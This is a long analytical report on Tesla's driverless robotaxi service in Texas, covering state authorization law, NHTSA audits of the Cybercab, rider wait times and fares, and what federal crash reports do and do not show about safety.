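The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, in force since September 1, 2017, allowed a car to drive itself on Texas roads with or without anyone inside. The car had to be capable of obeying traffic laws and have a recording device, proper registration and the usual insurance. Its automated driving system also had to comply with federal law and safety standards. A company that met these conditions could start without applying to the state or notifying it. If the car broke a traffic law, the owner of the automated system was legally considered the car's operator.

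The law also barred cities from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on automated vehicles, so Dallas could not cap the number of Teslas, charge a fee for them or keep them away from schools. Supporters of the bill argued that developers needed regulatory certainty to test their cars in Texas, according to the Texas House Research Organization. Separate city rules would have complicated even Tesla's small first zone in Dallas, which crossed into Highland Park. But cities cannot set any terms for a robotaxi company, even though their police and firefighters have to deal with its stalled cars. Dallas officials could ask questions and prepare when Tesla met with them before the launch, but they had no power to block it.

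### What Senate Bill 2807 added

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, kept the ban on city rules. It added a state authorization, issued by the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), for companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver. The applicant must state in writing that its cars meet the 2017 conditions and a new requirement that they be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", or stable stop, if the automated system fails. The law defines an automated vehicle as one capable of SAE Level 4 or 5, so a company that applies in effect certifies that its cars are at least Level 4.

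The company must also give the state police a plan that explains to emergency crews how to reach the company's support staff, how to tow the car and how to tell whether the automated system is on.

TxDMV does not test the cars, and by law it "shall approve" any application that meets the requirements. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, authorization is free and never expires. Running a driverless taxi company without it is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense. A short driving test would not prove much about software that fails rarely, but Texas could have asked applicants for their mileage, crash history or number of remote takeovers, none of which it requires.

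The law is also unclear about remote driving. It defines a human driver as a person "in an automated motor vehicle", so a Tesla employee steering a Houston car from Palo Alto doesn't count as one. It waives the need for a licensed driver only while the automated system is engaged, and it doesn't specify whether the waiver still applies when a remote operator has taken over.

### The launch came before the requirement

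The Legislature told state agencies to adopt detailed rules by December 1, 2025, and gave companies until the 90th day after those rules took effect to get authorization. The last rules took effect on February 27, 2026, which made May 28 the first day of enforcement. If they had taken effect on December 1, authorization would have been required from March 1, and Tesla would have needed it for its April launch.

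Tesla probably could not have obtained state authorization before the launch even if it had wanted to. In *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), a press release dated April 21, three days after the launch, TxDMV announced that companies could now apply. There is little reason to think Tesla hurried to beat the deadline, since the application is easy to complete. Waymo had also started in both cities before the requirement applied.

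Another part of the law, which the grace period did not cover, has been in force since September 1, 2025. It treats a robotaxi service as a ride-hailing company, which needs the same kind of state permit as Uber. It also exempts automated cars from the rule that ride-hailing vehicles must have four doors, which later helped the two-door Cybercab.

### When Texas can suspend a service

TxDMV can now suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization. To do so over a safety problem, it must find that a car is unsafe and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must then notify the company and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company certifies that it has done so, the authorization remains in effect.

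If the company doesn't, TxDMV issues a decision, and the company has 10 days to ask for a review. The suspension takes effect only when the decision is final. The company can then demand an administrative hearing, and if the state does not hold one within 60 days, the authorization is automatically reinstated. TxDMV can suspend a company immediately only for failing to keep its paperwork up to date.

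The public can look up a company's authorization and file safety complaints online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). However, TxDMV warns that it is unlikely to act on a complaint that does not involve a risk of serious injury or death. State and local police handle ordinary traffic offenses and issue the ticket to the company.

### 42 cars on the list

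The new registry gave the public its first official count of Tesla's Texas fleet. It listed 42 Teslas, 577 Waymos and 317 cars from Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* also reports 47 vehicles from Nuro, another self-driving company, and 35 from Zoox.

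Electrek reported that Tesla had certified its Model Ys as Level 4, while EVXL wrote that the certification applied only to the Cybercab. EVXL is probably wrong, because Tesla's customers were riding in Model Ys at the time, and without authorization for those cars, Tesla would have had to stop its driverless rides on May 28.

Texas authorizes the company, which then adds cars to its own list or removes them, so the 42 "permits" that Electrek reported were entries on Tesla's list. Listing a car is free and does not oblige the company to use it. A listed car may be in a repair shop, or parked until the company is ready to put it in service. Tesla could therefore legally run at most 42 cars without a driver at that point, and fewer were carrying passengers.

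How much smaller it is depends on which count is used. EVXL reported that Robotaxi Tracker had found 20 Teslas carrying passengers without an employee on board in the seven days before May 26, 14 in Austin and three each in Dallas and Houston. Dnistran's figure of 39, taken from the same site a few days later, probably covers a longer period. In mid-June, Electrek found 26 Teslas active in Texas over a week, 14 of them driverless.

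The cars with monitors probably needed authorization too, because a monitor in the front passenger seat would not normally count as a human driver under the law. Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, from May 2026, put Austin's remaining monitors in that seat, which suggests that Axios was using a stock phrase when it described them as "behind the wheel" a month earlier.

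Some of Waymo's 577 cars may also have been idle, but that cannot explain the gap between the companies. Austin officials counted more than 250 Waymo vehicles and about 50 Teslas in that city alone, according to a presentation cited by Reuters. The Tesla figure is higher than the company's statewide total on the registry two weeks later, perhaps because the officials rounded up or included cars that Tesla had stopped using. Tesla's list had grown to nearly 2,000 cars by early December, though those may not all have been in service either.

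### Why California still requires a driver

A driverless taxi company in California needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission. Tesla has instead continued to operate under its charter-party permit, and in November 2026 it still had an employee at the wheel of every car in the Bay Area.

Texas lets a company vouch for its own cars, while California requires it to satisfy regulators before it can remove the driver. Tesla's taxis have someone in the driver's seat in San Francisco but not in Dallas, and because the rules differ, this is weak evidence that the software drives better in Dallas. California does allow driverless taxis, and Waymo has obtained the permits and runs them there.

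### What NHTSA can do

NHTSA regulates vehicles, but it doesn't license taxi services or approve new car designs in advance. As Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains, the agency sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency checks afterward. It can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. It also collects crash reports under its Standing General Order from companies that run automated vehicles.

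NHTSA began its first inquiry into the robotaxis the day after the Austin launch in June 2025, asking Tesla for more information after videos showed cars speeding, braking suddenly and entering the wrong lane. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) fairly put "investigates" in quotation marks, since the agency had described only a request for information and not a formal defect investigation. The videos were good evidence of individual mistakes but could not show how common such mistakes were. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a recall.

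### The Cybercab audit

The Model Ys that Tesla used in Dallas and Houston have a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so they fit standards written for human drivers. The Cybercab has none of these permanently attached. On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car. The audit aims partly to determine how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

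A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. In *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), NHTSA asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls attached and, if so, how removing them was compatible with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment. Other requests concerned mirrors and self-cancelling turn signals, which switch off when the steering wheel turns back. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) also cites the brake standard, which requires a foot control.

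Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving. The argument has some force, because software that sees through cameras has no use for a mirror. But NHTSA is already rewriting its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and told the public that the existing ones stay in force until it finishes. It would have less need to rewrite them if they already exempted driverless cars. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, petitioned NHTSA and won its approval in July 2026.

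Lambert emphasized a possible penalty of $139 million, the maximum for failing to answer the order fully and truthfully. The penalty is up to $27,874 a day, so a single continuing violation would take nearly 14 years to reach the maximum.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA moved the deadline from September 30 to October 30. Rivers reported on November 6 that Tesla had replied, but the public version is a single sentence in which Tesla declares the entire file confidential business information, so outsiders cannot judge its defense. NHTSA had announced no conclusion by that date, and Tesla offered Cybercab rides in Dallas on November 19.

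Tesla has to certify to Texas that its automated driving systems comply with federal safety standards, so a finding against the Cybercab could put its authorization there in doubt.

### Driving over the speed limit

William White, the Austin police lieutenant who oversees autonomous-vehicle safety for the city, told Reuters that Tesla's robotaxis tended to exceed posted speed limits. On test rides in 2025, he consistently saw them drive 5 mph over. Tesla told him it was safer to keep up with traffic. White replied that the police would never "advocate that you program your vehicles to speed".

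Tesla's answer implies that the speeding was deliberate rather than a software error. Its argument is reasonable on a busy road, where a slower car makes other drivers brake or overtake, but it cannot justify speeding on an empty street. Texas law doesn't settle in advance whether Tesla may set its cars to speed, because it only requires a car to be "capable" of obeying traffic laws, and a car set to speed is still capable of driving more slowly.

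That leaves traffic tickets, and White said Tesla had received none in Austin. This is weak evidence that the cars had stopped speeding, since police often ignore drivers who are 5 mph over the limit. White also rode in the cars before the Dallas and Houston launch, and Tesla may have changed the software since.

The argument for exceeding the speed limit to keep up with traffic is weakest near schools. In a 20 mph school zone, a car going 25 mph hits with 56% more energy than one going 20. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the limit in active school zones. The agency opened a file, DP26010, on October 9 to decide whether to investigate.

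The petitioner supplied three videos from social media. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries. The fourth incident may be the petition itself, which the agency logged under a complaint number. Three videos are too few to show how often the cars speed past schools. But Tesla's cars run closely related software, so even a few clear cases could indicate a fault that many of them share.

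NHTSA estimated that the petition covered 1,000 vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, called this the first federal figure for the size of Tesla's fleet, though he suspected it came from the Texas registry and included cars not in service. The figure may not be a count at all, since NHTSA had used the same round number a month earlier for the Cybercab alone, when Tesla had registered only 45 of them in Texas.

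Lambert noted that federal rules require NHTSA to rule on the petition within 120 days, or by about January 21, 2027. The agency had not announced a decision by early December. If it grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could lead to a recall.

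## What did riders in Dallas and Houston get?

Riders who found a car in the first weeks got a cheap and often smooth trip. Finding one could take an hour or more, and in Dallas the car sometimes stopped a 15-minute walk from the destination. Later riders in both cities had similar problems with where the cars would stop. Nobody appears to have measured the waits in either city again.

### Reuters' test rides

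On a Monday afternoon in spring 2026, a Reuters reporter tried to get from Southern Methodist University to Dallas City Hall, about five miles south and normally a 20-minute drive. He first requested a ride at 4:55 p.m. For 36 minutes the Tesla app showed only messages about high demand or a lack of nearby cars. Then it offered him a car with a 19-minute wait. The car spent nearly 35 minutes on surface streets instead of taking the freeway downtown, and dropped him at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall.

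That adds up to about 105 minutes. When he started looking, Uber was quoting an 8-minute wait and a 22-minute ride, or 30 minutes in all. Finding and waiting for the car accounted for 47 minutes of the 75-minute difference, the walk for 15 and the slower ride for 13.

The reporter pressed the support button, and an agent told him the area was "restricted", although it was inside Tesla's published map. He also booked rides to two other places downtown, and both times the app planned to drop him about 15 minutes' walk away. On the trip to one of them, a farmers' market, he ended up across a freeway, and the suggested walk went under littered overpasses. All three drop-offs were far from his destinations, which suggests that Tesla had closed part of downtown to its cars, as the agent said, rather than that the software had failed to find the entrances.

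On another ride, the software did seem to have trouble with a left turn in front of a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. The car missed the turn four times, each time driving straight on and circling back. It made the turn soon after the reporter described the problem to a remote attendant.

In Houston, another reporter got one ride on a weeknight. When she tried again, the app offered her the same car, 13 minutes away, and later canceled the booking. She searched for another 30 minutes, found nothing and took an Uber.

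Reuters described only four or five rides in the two cities, too few to give an average wait. It ran a larger test in Austin, where a reporter checked the app's waiting times eight times a day for three weeks in April, or about 170 times. The wait was over 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks. No car was available on 27% of them. It is unclear whether the "half" includes the checks that found no car. If it does, a customer had about an even chance of getting a car within 15 minutes, and if it doesn't, about a one in four chance.

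Reporters from the Austin American-Statesman waited 29 and 13 minutes for their two Teslas, according to Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026). The newspaper put the average wait for a Waymo in Austin at three to six minutes, or 10 to 15 at peak times.

Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* (2026) puts Tesla's availability much lower, at below 20% of operating hours. That figure cannot be right for Austin's whole fleet, since Reuters found a car on 73% of its checks there. It may be right for the driverless cars alone, or for the new cities.

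### How long would one car keep people waiting?

A simplified example with assumed numbers shows why waits are long when a city has only one car. The example assumes that the car averages 20 mph in a square zone five miles on each side, about the area of Tesla's first Houston zone. On a grid of streets, two random points in the square are on average a third of a side apart in each direction, or about 3.3 miles in total. The car therefore needs about 10 minutes to reach a customer and another 10 to drive to a random destination. If the rider takes two minutes to get in and two to get out, each job lasts 24 minutes, so the car can serve at most two and a half riders an hour, and fewer when charging time is included.

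These assumptions are fairly generous. One early Dallas trip averaged about 19 mph, but the ride to City Hall was much slower. The average trip on Austin's first day was also longer, at about four and a half miles.

When the car is free, the average customer waits 10 minutes for it, and a customer in the opposite corner of the square waits 30. But if the car carries two riders an hour, it is busy for 48 minutes of each hour, so someone who opens the app at a random moment has an 80% chance of finding it busy. That person waits roughly 12 minutes for the current job to end and 10 more for the car to arrive. If another customer books it first, the wait grows by 24 minutes.

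In this example, a rider who loses the car once waits about 46 minutes, or about 70 after losing it twice. The Dallas reporter's 55 minutes falls between those figures, but the comparison is rough because the Dallas zone was larger and may have had two or three cars by then.

A single taxi with an excellent human driver would keep people waiting just as long as in this example, so the waits don't depend on how well the car drives. Electrek argues that the shortage of cars is itself a safety problem, because Tesla does not trust its software enough to deploy more. Musk lent this some support on the April earnings call, when he said "rigorous validation" was limiting the expansion. Caution could also explain why the cars avoid freeways and parts of downtown, but not four missed left turns, which look like an ordinary software failure.

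### What early riders filmed

Alvarez summed up riders' reports from the first 48 hours as "smooth, assertive, and uneventful", apart from minor problems such as navigation quirks. Chris Ramos, the Dallas resident whose car circled a hotel, had a more eventful trip. The Miami Herald described several videos from that ride by Ramos, who posts on X as TexasTSLA. In one, the car waited at a red light where Ramos thought it could have turned right, and a driver behind honked four times before going around. In another, the screen had frozen on an instruction to exit safely while the car was moving at 40 mph.

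The most dangerous moment came when the car missed an exit and entered a highway. It sped up, then slowed down to look for a place to pull over, in traffic that Ramos estimated was moving at 80 to 90 mph. A support agent came on the line, but the connection failed within seconds. It was reasonable for a Level 4 car in trouble to look for somewhere to stop, but not to slow down in fast traffic before finding a place. Ramos said he would not recommend the service to his grandmother.

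OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, covers the same ride, so it doesn't provide a second eyewitness account. On April 20, a day after Ramos posted the highway video, Alvarez wrote that no major incidents had surfaced in either city. That claim is defensible only if "major" means a crash or an injury.

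Videos like these are good evidence that something happened, but they don't reliably show how often it happens. Many early riders were Tesla fans, who may be more inclined to post good rides. But a car stuck in a loop attracts more viewers than an uneventful trip to a restaurant. Ramos, whose profile says he loves "finding bugs and hacks for Teslas", was probably more likely than most riders to notice a fault and film it.

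Ride videos are especially misleading about waits because people who never got a car couldn't film a ride. The launch-weekend videos from Dallas may also all show the same car. The Reuters test rides are a better guide to an ordinary customer's experience because the reporters would have had a story whether the rides went well or badly.

### Fares

One early rider in Dallas paid $6.15 for a 2.25-mile trip that took seven minutes. Alvarez reported that Waymo's price for the same trip was about $13.93, which made Tesla 56% cheaper. Ramos paid around $18 for about 11 miles. Both fares fit a charge of $3 plus $1.40 a mile, which gives $6.15 and $18.40, but two fares are too few to establish the formula, especially since one is rounded.

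The Waymo comparison covers one trip at one moment, and ride-hailing prices can change with demand. Reuters compared its Dallas trip with Uber's times but not with Uber's price.

The rider saved $7.78 by choosing Tesla. A customer who had to wait half an hour longer for the Tesla would save about $16 per hour of extra waiting. Some people would accept that, especially if they wanted to try a driverless car, but few would on the way to work. Low fares also make a shortage worse, because they attract more customers than one or two cars can carry. Uber raises its prices when cars are scarce, which deters some customers and shortens the wait for the rest.

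### Rides from August to October

Ramos was still riding in August, and Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* collected his posts from that month. On August 17, a Robotaxi left him three miles from where he had parked, which he attributed to the late hour. At 9:30 that night, the app showed a message that his destination was too far for the car's "remaining service time".

Two days later he took three rides. On the second, the car missed the drop-off, and Ramos wrote that support had to "manually drive us to our destination". If he meant that an operator steered the car, this was a remote takeover that ended safely, which crash reports don't cover. He may only have meant that support changed the route. On the third ride, the car kept passing the destination until his group gave up and walked. On August 21 he filmed another Robotaxi stuck in the middle of the road and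 wrote that he was "done taking these rides".

Reggie Overton, a self-described "Tesla Ambassador" riding in Texas, perhaps in the same city, got an estimate of 66 minutes for a 2.3-mile trip that he could have walked in about 45. Support told him the estimate was a bug. It fell to 16 minutes and then rose to 57, although the route never changed. An agent said he could not reroute the car. Overton's group got out and called an Uber. Tesla announced a refund after his post went viral.

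Electrek's editor had seen about a dozen such problems in a week. Tesla's driverless cars had averaged roughly 15,000 miles a week between January and July. At four and a half miles a ride, that is about 3,300 rides a week, or perhaps half as many if the mileage includes trips without passengers. A dozen problems would be four to seven per thousand rides. This is a very rough minimum because most riders probably don't post about a bad drop-off, though the rate would be lower if the cars were driving more by August.

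Long detours also continued in Austin. In September, a rider there said a 10-minute trip had taken 70 minutes because the car could not use highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*).

The best later test in Houston came in October, when Ethan McKanna tried the service after Tesla extended the zone from the northwestern suburbs to downtown and Bellaire. McKanna created Robotaxi Tracker and had worked at Tesla that summer. He posted a video of the app refusing a downtown pickup well inside the published map (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*). For another trip, the app quoted about 40 minutes in the car to go two blocks. McKanna said that robotaxi companies often publish maps that include places they don't serve, but he called Houston's "by far the most egregious" case he had seen.

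Six months after the launch, Tesla was still advertising places where its cars would not stop. The Dallas reporter had at least got within a 15-minute walk of City Hall in spring, but McKanna could not get picked up at the spot he chose.

Waits in Houston had probably become shorter, though the evidence is indirect. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, put the fleet there at 34 cars. That is one car for every 7.5 square miles of the roughly 254-square-mile zone, compared with one for every 25 on the launch weekend. In the simplified example, that would cut the average drive to a customer from 10 minutes to about five and a half, if a car was free. But a larger zone also allows longer trips, which keep cars busy longer. Austin had about one car for every five square miles in April, and Reuters still found none available on 27% of its checks.

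Tesla added Cybercabs to its Model Y fleet in Dallas in November, as Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The Cybercabs should shorten waits if they increase the number of cars in service, but groups of three or more still have to wait for a Model Y.

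## What do the crash records show about safety?

Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, three of them with injuries, by Motorhead's count. The early crashes happened with an employee on board, so they are poor evidence of how the software drives alone. If Tesla's numbers are right, the later figures suggest that the driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The cars have driven far too few miles to show anything about the risk of death.

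### What companies must report

The crash counts come from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, six days before Tesla opened in Austin. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

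A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It has until the 15th of the following month to report a lesser crash if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. The company must therefore report a robotaxi that scrapes a pole at 1 mph, even if the repair costs less than $1,000.

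The records can also include robotaxis that were hit while standing still, because the order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes damage or injury, whoever is at fault. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted companies to make as few judgment calls as possible about what qualifies. It also notes that automated technology can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary, for example if the car stopped where other drivers did not expect it to.

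Since 2025, however, the order has left out many such minor collisions. If a driver backs into a parked robotaxi, does $500 of damage and hurts nobody, the company normally doesn't have to report it, but it does have to report the same damage if the robotaxi backs into the other car.

For Level 2 systems, companies have to report only the most serious crashes. ArenaEV attributed Tesla's new reporting duty in Austin to how it ran the cars there, which put them in a category above Level 2. Tesla therefore has to report a scraped curb in Austin to the federal government, but not the same scrape by one of its taxis in San Francisco with an employee at the wheel and FSD (Supervised) on.

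NHTSA publishes the reports in a spreadsheet updated monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, each entry includes the company, the car's model, the month, the type of road, what the car collided with and a written description. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description, the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions.

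Companies do not have to report how many robotaxis they run or how far those cars drive, so the crash records alone cannot give a crash rate. *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese report from July, noted that Tesla seemed to have the best crash record in the United States, but that its fleet and mileage were much smaller than Waymo's.

### 14, 15 or 17 crashes?

In spring 2026, articles about Tesla's Austin service gave totals of 14, 15 and 17 crashes. Each total was correct when first counted. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) used the reports available in mid-February. A later release added a January crash in which a remote operator hit a construction barricade, which brought the total to the 15 given in Value The Markets' *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Achieves Injury-Free Record in Austin*. Two crashes in March raised it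 to 17.

The federal identification numbers of the crash reports confirm this. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists them for all 17 crashes. Fourteen are numbered 13648 or lower, the barricade crash is 14043, and the March crashes are 14630 and 14631.

The delay also affects counts of recent crashes. When ArenaEV wrote about the service in fall 2025, it knew of one crash from that September, but later records list four. Crash details can also change after the first report. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reported that Tesla took five months to add an injury and a hospital visit to one of its July 2025 reports, which originally listed only property damage.

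### What happened in the 17 crashes

For almost a year, Tesla was the only company that withheld every description of its automated cars' crashes. It argued that competitors could use the descriptions to judge its progress, which would harm it financially. In May 2026, it filed new versions of the reports with the descriptions visible. Electrek reproduced them in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* and concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault.

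In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla. The Tesla was stopped in six of them. Drivers rear-ended it at a red light, at a stop sign and in a left-turn lane. A scooter rider also hit it from behind, a pedicab clipped its mirror, and a city bus scraped its side with a bicycle rack. In the seventh, the Tesla was moving forward at 2 mph in a turn lane when an SUV hit it from behind, and the safety monitor later sought medical attention. In the eighth, a car reversed the wrong way out of a parking aisle and into the side of the Tesla.

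The automated system hit something while driving forward four times. It drove into the chain across a parking lot entrance, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, and caught the car's mirror on a parked tow truck. In the fourth crash, the car punctured a tire on uneven pavement and struck a curb at 17 mph while pulling over. In two other crashes, the system backed into a wooden utility pole at 1 mph and a curb at 2 mph. Remote operators caused two more. In the remaining crash, a dog ran into the road. The car slowed and steered away but still hit the dog at 27 mph, and the dog ran off.

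Other road users caused eight of the 17 crashes, and a ninth involved a dog. The automated system caused six, all at 18 mph or less and without injuries, and remote operators accounted for the other two. Electrek is therefore right that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though only by nine to eight if the remote operators' crashes count against the system.

Tesla wrote these descriptions, and the wording can understate the car's role in a crash. In the trailer case, Tesla wrote that the hitch made contact with the car's mirror, although the trailer was parked and the car was moving at 18 mph. Other companies do this too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to judge from federal crash descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model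 identified only seven of these from the descriptions alone.

Comparisons with human drivers should include the eight Tesla crashes that other people caused. The usual human averages include such crashes, for example when a driver is hit while waiting at a red light, so leaving them out for Tesla alone would make its cars look safer than they are.

Self-driving cars are rear-ended much more often than they rear-end other vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. Tesla's 17 crashes fit this pattern. Another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind in five, and the Tesla never ran into the vehicle ahead. Electrek asked whether hesitant driving was partly to blame for the turn-lane crash. It may have been, but a person may also stop and creep forward while yielding, and one crash is not enough evidence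 to tell.

### One crash every 57,000 miles

Gioino (2026) estimated in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. With 14 crashes, that is one every 57,000 miles, a rate that has been widely quoted.

Luck has a large effect on a count that small. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Fourteen observed crashes are then compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of about 7.7 to 23.5 crashes over the same distance, or one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

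The mileage is also uncertain. Gioino put the fleet's total at about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, whereas Electrek had read about 500,000 off a chart in Tesla's earnings report. If "paid" means a customer was on board, the total excludes the miles the cars drove empty, though the crash count includes crashes on those miles. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened without a passenger. Counting only the other seven would halve the rate, to about one per 114,000 miles.

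Tesla's mileage total may also have included Bay Area miles, on which minor crashes did not have to be reported. Tesla had given 40,000 rides in California by the end of October. At four and a half miles each, those rides would account for 180,000 miles. Excluding them would raise the Austin rate to about one crash per 44,000 miles.

A safety monitor was in the car for all 17 crashes and almost all of the 800,000 miles, since Tesla's first driverless rides for customers came only on January 22. The crash rate therefore reflects the software and the monitor together. The records don't show how often a monitor stopped a car before it hit something, and without that number nobody can work out how many crashes the software would have had alone.

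### Three averages for human drivers

Gioino compared Tesla's rate with two human averages, and Electrek had used a third. American drivers average about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate almost nine times as high. Electrek's rough estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is one every 200,000 miles, and Tesla's own figure for human drivers' minor collisions is one every 229,000. Tesla's rate is about three and a half times as high as the first of these and four times as high as the second.

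The first comparison is the least fair because Tesla must report minor crashes to NHTSA that few people would report to the police, such as backing into a pole at 1 mph. In explaining its method, Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police. About 72% of the crashes in NHTSA's police-reported sample involve only property damage. Adding the estimated unreported crashes of both types changes the rate from one crash per 500,000 miles to about one per 226,000, close to Electrek's figure.

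That correction estimates how many crashes went unreported, but it still doesn't make the definitions match, because a driver who scrapes a tire on a curb may not consider it a crash.

Tesla estimated its figure of 229,000 miles indirectly rather than by counting minor collisions among American drivers, though it looks more suitable because it is for minor collisions. Tesla divided the country's total mileage by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes serious enough for a tow, then scaled the result using the ratio of minor to major collisions in Teslas that people drive manually. The "U.S. average" thus depends partly on what happens to Tesla owners and on what their cars record, which might not include contact as light as a pedicab brushing a mirror.

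All three human averages also include highway driving, where cars crash less often per mile than in a city. Tesla's cars stayed on city streets, so these averages make the robotaxis look worse, while the monitors made them look better. Gioino's headline was that the robotaxis are four times worse at driving than humans. That may be true, but this comparison cannot establish it.

### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

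In February, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The best answer so far came in July, from a study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

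The IIHS researchers avoided most of the problems in the Tesla comparisons. They compared Waymo with human drivers from the same areas and years, so both groups faced similar streets and traffic. They counted only crashes serious enough that a driver should report them to the police. By Jang's account, only about 22% of the Waymo reports in the sample met that standard.

The human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles, is about twice the national police-reported rate of one per 500,000 miles. Waymo would have looked much less impressive if it had been compared with the national average.

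The same study would be hard to do for Tesla. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, while Tesla only occasionally announces a total for its whole fleet. A rough estimate is possible from Jang's data. Jang collected 2,450 federal crash reports from all companies and judged that between 19% and 26% described crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. If the same share applies to Tesla's first 14 crashes, Tesla had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, or almost four per million miles, which is close to the human rate in the IIHS study.

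Three crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles. The human rate came from cities where Waymo operates, most of the reports Jang studied were not Tesla's, and Tesla's cars had safety monitors on board. Depending on how a crash is defined, the same 14 reports can make Tesla's cars look nine times worse than human drivers or about the same.

### The first two million driverless miles

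Tesla's driverless mileage grew slowly at first. On the July 22, 2026 earnings call, the company's AI chief reported a total of more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla announced at an event in Austin on September 3 that the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, called this a sharp increase in six weeks. Motorhead put the total at nearly two million by the end of September, and Tesla's safety report listed about 3.1 million as of October 18.

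On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari wrote in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles or earlier testing.

| Date in 2026 | Total miles | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 | – |
| September 3 | 1 million | 14,000 |
| September 30 | nearly 2 million | about 37,000 |
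| October 18 | 3.1 million | about 61,000 |
| December 2 | 10 million (may include supervised miles) | about 153,000 |

The July claim of no notable incidents is weak evidence of safety, even if it is true. The blog Live in the Future used a human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about one injury crash in 380,000 miles and would have none about 35% of the time.

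Whether the claim is true depends on what "notable" means. By Motorhead's count, the driverless cars had 24 reported crashes: three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September. The records contain no crashes from the first three months of driverless rides, when only a handful of cars ran without a monitor.

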